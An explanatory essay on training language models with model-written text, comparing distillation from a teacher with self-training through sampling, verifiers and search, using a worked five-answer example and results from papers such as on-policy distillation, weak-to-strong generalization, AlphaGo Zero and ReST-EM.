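# Distillation and self-improvement through search and reflection: what separates them and where they merge

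## Two ways to train a model on text that a model wrote

Distillation and self-training are two methods of improving a large language model by training it on text that a language model wrote. In distillation, a second, usually stronger model (the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and the model being trained (the student) learns to reproduce those answers. In self-training, the model answers the prompts itself, often many times each, and then trains on the answers that score well on a test.

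Distillation and self-training have so much in common that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats self-training as distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model. Distillation takes its training target from a better model, while self-training takes it from a score. A score can mark an answer as right even if no existing model produces that answer reliably, but only if the model being trained generates it. It is therefore an open question whether self-training can give a model a new ability or only makes it do more often what it could already do occasionally.

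Competition between developers depends partly on whether a model can gain new abilities from its own checked attempts or only from a better model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as common practice to train smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the outputs of closed ones. Most developers set rules for this in a licence or their terms of service. If new abilities come only from a better model, a follower can draw close to the leader but has no clear way past, and its progress slows when it loses access to the leader's outputs. If checked attempts are enough, a follower with the computing power and good tests could overtake the leader, and the dispute over what Chinese laboratories have taken from American models would matter less than it seems to.

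### A model as a distribution over answers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In their example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and its randomness is why the same prompt can lead to different answers.

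Because every token has a probability given the tokens before it, a whole answer y to a prompt x has one too:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Products like this one shrink fast, even when no single step is hard. If a derivation has thirty forks and the model takes the right branch at each one half the time, it will get the whole derivation right about once in a billion attempts.

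Suppose a prompt has five possible final answers. Each probability in the table is the total for all texts that end in that answer, whatever working comes before it. The base model is the model before the extra training.

| Answer | Correct? | Base model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | yes | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| D | yes | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| E | yes | one in a billion | negligible |

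The base model is usually wrong, but one attempt in ten ends in C or D. The teacher is right four times in five. Both models rarely produce E, although it is also correct.

Changing the temperature reshapes a model's distribution without any training. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the program divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows it. If each answer in the table were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise A from 0.60 to about 0.79 and cut the combined share of the correct answers from 0.10 to about 0.02. A temperature of 2 would lower A to 0.45 and raise the correct answers to 0.23. A low temperature helps when a model's most likely answer is correct, which is not the case here.

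Pretraining runs the network over enormous amounts of text and, at each position, adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Fine-tuning the base model on answer D raises the probability of D and lowers the combined probability of the other answers, because the total stays at one. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in making a current model: pretraining, instruction tuning on examples of instructions and responses, alignment to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced answers written by people in instruction tuning.

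### Two directions of KL divergence

Copying a teacher requires some measure of how far the student still is from it. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ∥ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y) times the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y). It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Because only P supplies the weights, swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Researchers call it forward KL when P is the teacher and Q is the student, and reverse KL when they are swapped.

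In the five-answer example, with natural logarithms, the forward KL from teacher to base model is about 2.03. Nearly all of it, 1.96, comes from D, which the teacher gives half the time and the base model almost never. The reverse KL is about 1.26, and its largest part, 1.08, comes from A, where the base model puts six times as much probability as the teacher does. D hardly enters the reverse sum at all, since the base model's own small probability for D is the weight. (The teacher's share of E has to be above zero, however small. An exact zero would make the reverse KL infinite.)

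Forward KL penalises a student for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher favours, and reverse KL penalises it for giving too much to outputs the teacher avoids. A student that can match its teacher perfectly learns the same distribution either way, so the direction matters when the student can't. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with a standard example, fitting a curve with a single hump to a distribution with more than one. Forward KL spreads the curve across all the humps and reverse KL settles it on one of them, which is why they are called "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking". *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out that, under forward KL, a student of limited capacity may become too diffuse and spread probability over outputs that the teacher would rarely give.

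The rule of thumb that reverse KL makes a student less varied than its teacher has limits. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that this tendency disappears when the gap between student and teacher becomes too large. It also proves that when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, forward and reverse KL become equivalent and both make the student more varied. In the paper's experiments with large language models, however, reverse KL did not make students more varied on average.

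### Verifiers and repeated attempts

Self-training needs no teacher, but it needs a verifier to score candidate answers. A verifier may be a set of unit tests that runs a program and checks its output, a proof checker, the rules of a game, a known correct answer, another model, or the model itself. Some are much more reliable than others. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions, up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers used a majority vote or a trained scoring model to pick the final answer, the best improvement in the share solved over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to select a correct answer that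 the model had produced.

The measure behind the first pair of figures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the base model in the example, p is 0.10, the sum of C, D and E, so its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The teacher's pass@1 is 0.80 and its pass@4 is above 0.99.

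*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public Python code. It used pass@k, a measure from earlier work on program generation that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems in one attempt and 70.2% in 100. For one mid-sized version of the model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. The higher temperature helped with 100 attempts because it made them more varied, and only one had to succeed.

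In practice nobody knows p, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew n answers per problem (200 in their tests), counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. With ten answers of which one is correct, it gives 0.40 for k = 4, where the simple formula gives 0.34. Averaged over many repetitions the first method is right and the simple formula comes out too low. Both depend on the attempts being independent draws from the model for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds violated where evaluators count the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

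For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average over its problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that on a single problem, pass@1 determines pass@k for every k. Across several problems, pass@k can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 0.50, as does a model that always solves one and never the other. At ten attempts, the first model reaches 0.999 and the second is still at 0.50. On its own, a gain in pass@1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to solve anything new.

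To have an even chance of seeing a particular answer at least once, we need k samples, where 1 − (1 − p)^k equals one half. When p is small, k ≈ 0.69/p, which is 69 samples for D and about 700 million for E. Brown and colleagues observe that any model which gives every sequence a probability above zero would solve every problem with unlimited samples. The base model "can" produce E in that sense, but the sense is uninformative because every such model would then have every ability. Experiments draw a limited number of samples. Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000, and AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, drew up to a million. Even with a million samples, E would have only a one in a thousand chance of appearing.

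With a limited number of attempts, results differ sharply from model to model. Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. None of the Pythia models they tried solved any of those problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because Pythia's training data contained less code.

### The two recipes on the five answers

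Distillation would train the base model to match the teacher's column. If it succeeded completely, the probability of D would rise from 0.01 to 0.50 and pass@1 from 0.10 to 0.80. Distillation doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so the student would also copy the teacher's mistakes and still answer A or B one time in five.

Self-training would start by sampling from the base model's column. A hundred attempts would yield, on average, sixty copies of A, thirty of B, nine of C and one of D. A reliable verifier would reject the copies of A and B, which are wrong, and the model would train on the remaining ten. D would be among them only because the sampling budget was large enough to produce it.

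Neither method reaches E, at least on this prompt, because the teacher almost never gives it and the verifier, which would accept it, never receives it. But a real model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, rather than storing five separate numbers for each one, so training on C and D, or on correct answers to quite different problems, might raise or lower the probability of E before anyone has sampled it.

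## Distillation: copying a teacher's output distribution

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. A developer trains a large teacher network, or averages the predictions of several, and then trains a small student network to imitate the result because the student takes less compute to run. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities, from text the teacher generated, or from the teacher's scores on text the student generated.

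### Matching softened probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked mainly with classifiers, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. An ordinary training example supplies only the right label, while a trained network supplies a probability for every wrong one as well. For one handwritten 2, it might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, and for another 2 it might do the reverse. These numbers record which 2s look like 3s, but they are too small to have much effect on the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore raised the temperature T in the formula that turns raw scores z into probabilities q:

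qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the 3 in this example is a millionth as likely as the 2. At a temperature of 20, the 3 is half as likely as the 2 and the 7 is about a third as likely, so a student that gets either probability wrong incurs a noticeable loss.

For each training example, the teacher produces softened probabilities p, the student produces its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and training lowers the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. The cross-entropy equals the forward KL from teacher to student plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other. Its slope with respect to each of the student's raw scores is (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. Training therefore lowers a score when the student's probability is above the teacher's, raises it when it is below, and stops when the two match. If the correct labels are available, a second term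 with a smaller weight rewards the student for predicting them at a temperature of 1:

loss = w · T² · (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log q_correct)

The factor T² makes up for the smaller slopes that softening produces. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

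### Training on text the teacher wrote

A classifier makes one choice, but a translation or a proof is a long series of them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, first applied the 2015 method at every word of a reference translation, with the teacher's next-word probabilities as the target. They then set out to match whole sentences. For a source sentence s and a possible translation t, with q as the teacher's distribution and p as the student's, the loss is

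−Σₜ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

The sum runs over every possible translation, which is far too many to compute. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single sentence ŷ, the best they could find with beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial sentences at each step. The loss becomes −log p(ŷ | s), which is ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that the teacher produced. Sampling sentences from the teacher at random instead gives the full loss on average. Either way, the student needs only the teacher's text, whereas the other forms of distillation need access to its probabilities.

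In English-to-German translation, the teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Model | Most likely word at each step | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, normal training | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, sentence-level distillation | 18.9 | 19.0 |

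Without beam search, the sentence-level student beat its own teacher, because it had been trained on the teacher's beam search outputs. It was also much less varied. The sentence it produced by choosing the most likely word at each step held 16.9% of its total probability on average, compared with 0.9% for the normally trained student.

### Grading the student's own text

A student trained on the teacher's text practises continuing only text of the teacher's quality, but when it runs alone it has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and further mistakes become more likely.

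*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* addresses this by having the student write the training text. For a prompt x, the student π_S samples an answer y, the teacher π_T supplies its next-token distribution at each position, and training lowers the average divergence D between the two:

loss = average over x, and over y sampled from π_S, of (1/|y|) Σₙ D( π_T(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ∥ π_S(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

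The divergence D can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend of the two, and the best choice varied by task. The calculation treats the sampled text as fixed, so the student is not rewarded for producing text that is easier to match. In experiments with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million, the improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of older distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic reasoning.

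Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, uses reverse KL and reduces the method to four steps. The student samples an answer. The teacher reads it once and returns the probability that it would have given each token. Each token's grade is then

log π_T(token) − log π_S(token)

and a standard reinforcement learning update makes well-graded tokens more likely and badly graded ones less likely. In one example, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and forgot that they melt. The teacher's worst grades went to the tokens that opened the mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong final answer went almost unpunished, since it followed predictably from what came before.

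The lab favors on-policy distillation largely because it uses less compute. It cites the Qwen3 team's results on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. Reinforcement learning raised a student's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800. In a more controlled comparison, the lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps, using a fiftieth to a hundredth of the compute. In distillation, the teacher scores every token the student writes, rather than giving one score for the whole answer as in reinforcement learning.

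That saving leaves out the reinforcement learning run that made the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab itself argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on searching for a good strategy, and that distillation is a shortcut once someone has found one. The comparison therefore measures how much computation a student needs to learn a known strategy, and doesn't estimate how much it would take to find one without the teacher.

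The advantage of on-policy distillation over plain training on teacher-written text is also in dispute. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that plain training would take 9 to 30 times as much compute to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024, but it extrapolated the figure for plain training from a shorter run. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tuned each method separately and found nearly identical accuracy, with on-policy distillation using 14.8 to 23.1 times as many GPU-hours for training. Unlike Thinking Machines, they combined several specialist teachers that had all started from the same checkpoint as the student, and they kept only successful teacher answers. When they reran four published comparisons with better-tuned baselines, the reported advantage of on-policy training shrank in all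 four.

Developers have not settled on one method either. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models built with on-policy distillation from several teachers. Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 were instead fine-tuned on teacher-written text.

### The five answers again

In the five-answer example, a temperature of 2 changes the teacher's probabilities for A, B, C and D from 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 to about 0.17, 0.17, 0.29 and 0.37. A student that matches these softened probabilities exactly also matches the original ones at a temperature of 1, where it is right 80% of the time.

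Fine-tuning on a thousand sampled teacher answers gives the same result, since about 800 of them end in C or D, the correct answers. If we instead fine-tune only on the teacher's most likely answer, as Kim and Rush did, every example is D, and a student that learns this perfectly is always right. With the base model as the teacher, the most likely answer would be A, and the same procedure would produce a student that is always wrong.

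In on-policy distillation the base model is the student, and it writes the answers that the teacher grades. If each answer were a single token, the grades would be:

| Answer | Correct? | Share of the student's attempts | Grade at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 60% | −1.79 |
| B | no | 30% | −1.10 |
| C | yes | 9% | +1.20 |
| D | yes | 1% | +3.91 |

The average grade, weighted by how often each answer appears, is −1.26, which is the negative of the reverse KL. D has by far the best grade but appears in one attempt in a hundred, and an answer the student never samples gets no grade. This is why Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tunes on teacher-written text, which can make unfamiliar tokens likely enough to sample, and then uses on-policy distillation.

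### The ceiling argument

All these methods seem to share a limit, and the argument for it is short:

1. Training moves the student towards the lowest value of the loss.
2. The loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's.
3. A student with the teacher's distribution is right exactly as often as the teacher.
4. Therefore distillation cannot make a student better than its teacher.

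*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for several teachers. If each training example comes from a teacher picked at random, the student minimizes its loss by matching the average of the teachers' distributions. The student's expected score is then the average of the teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the best teacher's.

The first three premises imply that a perfect copy performs exactly as well as its teacher. The conclusion also assumes that the student becomes a perfect copy, even on prompts outside its training set, that users sample from it the same way they would from the teacher, and that its training target was the teacher's unaltered distribution. Students have beaten their teachers when one or more of these assumptions failed.

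### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on human games from the chess site Lichess. The models received the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Each trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.001, so that a model almost always played its most likely move, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player whose games they had trained on.

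The surplus came from averaging the choices of many weak players. Weak players often find a reasonable move, and they blunder in different ways, so the good move can be the most common one even if no single player chooses it reliably. Sampling at a low temperature then works like a majority vote. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

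A majority vote fails when the voters share the same mistake. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variation between players' moves in its training games. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one.

The five answers behave in the same way. An exact copy of the teacher, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, is right about 94% of the time instead of 80%. Human chess players have no temperature setting, but a teacher that is a language model does, and lowering it too removes the student's advantage.

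Hinton and colleagues had used averaging more directly in 2015, when they trained ten speech recognition models and averaged their predictions. This raised accuracy on short stretches of audio from 58.9% for a single model to 61.1%. A student the same size as that single model, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8%.

### Imperfect copies

A student can beat a single teacher of its own size, which averaging over many teachers cannot explain. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, started it from new random parameters and trained it on the teacher's outputs for the same images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, one teacher had an error rate of 17.69% and its student 16.69%. The student did slightly worse, at 16.93%, when it also trained on the correct labels.

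All four networks of this type improved on CIFAR-100, but on the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students did worse than their teachers. Having each student teach the next soon stopped helping. The first teacher had an error rate of 17.69%, and the next three generations had error rates of 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72%. Small language models also improved, but only when they trained on both the real text and the teacher's outputs.

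An exact copy would have made the teacher's mistakes on new images, so the students must have differed from their teachers there, correcting more mistakes than they introduced. The students did not learn their teachers' mistakes in training, because they saw the teachers' outputs only for the training images, on which the teachers generally reached 100% accuracy, according to Furlanello and colleagues. Averaging the predictions of two successive students lowered the error rate further, to 15.39%, which could only happen if the two made partly different mistakes.

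It is less clear why the teacher's outputs were better training targets than plain labels. Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong categories, removing any information about which categories resemble each other, and the student still reached 17.43%. In another test, they discarded those probabilities and only weighted each example by the teacher's confidence, and the student reached 17.42%. So for this network, about a quarter of the improvement remained without any information about how the categories relate.

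### What the student already knew

A student can also begin with more knowledge than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see what it could do with good supervision. Their measure is the share of the gap that the weak labels recovered:

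performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (large model with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the large model. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered roughly half of this gap across a range of language tasks when they trained it on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

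The large model's advantage over its teacher came from pretraining, which had already given it most of what it needed. The weak labels mainly showed it which task to perform. Burns and colleagues caution that their test may be easier than the real problem, because the pretraining text already contained human-level answers to such tasks.

A student can outperform its teacher only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a strong student outperforms a weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that reproduces the teacher exactly therefore has no guaranteed gain. According to the paper, a student trained for too long starts to fit the weak teacher's errors.

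Closely copying a weaker teacher can make a student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 into a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 56.7%, and the student's score fell to about 50%. In the 2023 experiments, the large model had not yet learned to apply its knowledge to the task, so even poor labels helped. This student had already been trained to reason, and matching the teacher token by token overwrote some of what it could do.

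### Aiming past the teacher

Feng and colleagues avoided the loss by changing what the student copied. Their method is close to one called reward extrapolation, which *Learning beyond Teacher* introduced earlier in 2026. In the notation of *ErrOPD* (2026), the grade for each token becomes

[log π_T − log π_S] + (λ − 1) · [log π_T − log π_B]

where π_B is the student's starting checkpoint. The first bracket is the ordinary on-policy grade, and the second measures how far the teacher differs from the student's starting point. With λ at 1 the second bracket vanishes and the method is plain copying. With λ at 1.25, the usual setting, the target lies a little beyond the teacher. In the five-answer example, a student that reached this target would be right about 93% of the time, compared with the teacher's 80%. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that values above 1 consistently improved on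 plain on-policy distillation in mathematics and programming. Extrapolation will also exaggerate a teacher's bad habits if those are what set it apart from the starting model.

Feng and colleagues dropped the first bracket and kept a version of the second. Their 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 28.5% before reinforcement learning and 51.3% after it. They graded each of the student's candidate tokens by how much that training had raised or lowered the token's probability in the teacher, and added a penalty for moving too far from the student's starting point. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, whereas ordinary copying of the same teacher had lowered its score.

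The extra information came from the automatic checks in the small model's reinforcement learning, and the student combined it with abilities it already had. The method is sensitive to its settings. The best penalty strength varied between pairings, and training on longer answers made one student worse, possibly because the small models' probabilities become unreliable late in an answer they would not have written.

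### What the ceiling limits

The ceiling holds exactly for a perfect copy sampled the same way as the teacher. It also predicts results well in the most common use of distillation, where a small student learns from a larger, better model. Hinton's small digit network and Kim and Rush's translation model (with beam search) both performed slightly worse than their teachers.

A student with another source of correct answers can outperform its teacher, up to the limit of that source. Averaging several teachers stops helping where most of them make the same mistake. In weak-to-strong training, the practical limit is how well the student could perform if trained on correct labels, and plain fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that limit. Extrapolation continues in a direction found during the teacher's training, but going further is not guaranteed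 to keep helping.

Copying a rival's model may be enough to overtake it if the developer's own model has stronger pretraining, or if the developer can combine several teachers with different weaknesses. Both approaches make better use of knowledge that the teachers or the student already have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their chess models, noting that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

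## Search: generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the good ones

A developer with no stronger model to copy has to build a training target from its own model's output, usually through search. The model produces many candidates, a verifier scores them, and the developer keeps the best. Training on those makes good answers more likely, and the cycle can then repeat.

### The filtering rule

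Suppose the verifier gives each answer y a score r(x, y) of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Discarding the failures turns the model's distribution π into a new one:

π_new(y | x) = π(y | x) · r(x, y) / p

Here p is the total probability of all the answers that pass, which is the model's pass@1. The failures drop to zero, and dividing by p makes the rest add up to one again. In the five-answer example p is 0.10, so every correct answer becomes ten times as likely:

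| Answer | Correct? | Base model | After filtering | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | no | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | yes | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| D | yes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| E | yes | one in a billion | one in a hundred million | negligible |

A model that learned the filtered column perfectly would always be right, unlike the teacher, but it would still produce C nine times as often as D. The filter removes errors and keeps the ratios among correct answers, so it would not favour D even if D were the better method. Filtering again would change nothing, because every answer already passes.

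In practice the developer filters a limited number of samples, so rare answers can be lost. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 answers to each problem in MATH. With 32 draws, the base model in the example would produce about three correct answers. D would have a 72% chance of being missing, and E would almost certainly be missing. The formula makes E ten times as likely, but fine-tuning on a sample without E could easily make it rarer.

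Training on unfiltered samples also makes a model lose rare answers without improving it. Over many rounds, the model can lose its less common facts and styles, which researchers call model collapse. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert attributes this mostly to loops in which a single model trains on its own unfiltered text, and lists strong quality filters among the ways to avoid it.

### Best-of-N selection

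Best-of-N selection draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. With a reliable pass-or-fail verifier, its success rate is pass@N. For N = 4, the base model's success rate is 0.34, made up of 0.31 for C and 0.03 for D. As N grows, the result approaches the values in the filtered column of the table.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a limit on how far this selection can move a model's distribution:

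KL(best-of-N ∥ base model) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues showed that the true divergence can be smaller than the right-hand side, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. In the five-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.62 for N = 100, while the true divergences are 0.22 and 2.30. The formula is close to exact when no two answers tie and each is so rare that the model seldom produces it twice.

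Because the limit grows with the logarithm of N, each additional unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. A model that always answered E would have a divergence of 20.7 from the base model, and best-of-N would need at least about 2.7 billion samples to reach that.

Search takes this many attempts partly because it scores only finished answers. A model completes the derivation with thirty forks correctly about once in a billion attempts. If a verifier could mark each step as the model wrote it, the model would need only about two tries per fork, or sixty in all. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best continuation block by block, which also requires scoring unfinished answers, generally gives a similar trade-off between score and divergence with a tenth of the samples.

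### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned to score unfinished games by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a neural network whose parameters were random. For any board position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win. Training repeats four steps:

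1. From the current position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. At each branch, a simulation takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions already explored beyond that move, and the other is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried. At a position not yet in the tree, the network supplies a value, and the program updates the averages along the path.
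2. The number of simulations that passed through each move determines a new set of move probabilities, q. The program picks its move from q, then searches again for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z.
3. Training moves the network's p towards the search's q, and its v towards the actual result z.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and guides the next round of searches.

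The loss in step 3, leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ q(move) log p(move)

The second term is the cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues used for distillation, except that the targets come from the search instead of a teacher. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

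| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

The network alone, playing whichever move it considered most likely, was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Training the network to copy the search had therefore given it much of the search's strength. Search still added 2,130 points. Another round of training is worthwhile only while search improves on the network's own choices, because otherwise the network has nothing better to copy.

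Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred previously unknown variations. This is strong evidence that self-training can produce abilities the starting model lacked, at least in Go, since the network began by playing at random and learned from no human games.

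### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow tree search and the "apprentice" is a fast network that learns to imitate it. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

Their experiments measured the copying and the search separately. An apprentice trained on the moves of a plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search, so the copy was about as strong as the original. They then used the apprentice to guide a new search, which won 97% of its games against the plain one. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search, which slowed it about as much as the guidance did, produced a win rate of only 56%.

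The apprentice's strength also depends on what it copies from the search. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the share of simulations that went through each move. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its target penalised it less for confusing two moves of similar strength. This kind of target also keeps some probability on the runner-up moves, which the next search may find to be better.

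### What happens to failed attempts

Language model developers have often used the same loop with repeated sampling in place of tree search. Their methods treat failures in different ways.

In tree search, a failed line of play still affects the training target. If a move keeps leading to poor positions, its average value falls, the search visits it less often, and the network learns to give it less probability. AlphaGo Zero also trains on lost games, as examples of positions from which the player went on to lose.

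Each round of ReST-EM, a method that Singh and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind, samples answers, discards those that fail, and fine-tunes the original base model on the rest. It keeps at most ten correct answers per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. On MATH, a large PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while one round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. Repeating the process therefore helped slightly more than drawing more samples in one round, perhaps because the improved model could solve training problems that the base model had missed. On APPS, a programming benchmark with about a third as many training problems, a second round made results worse, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

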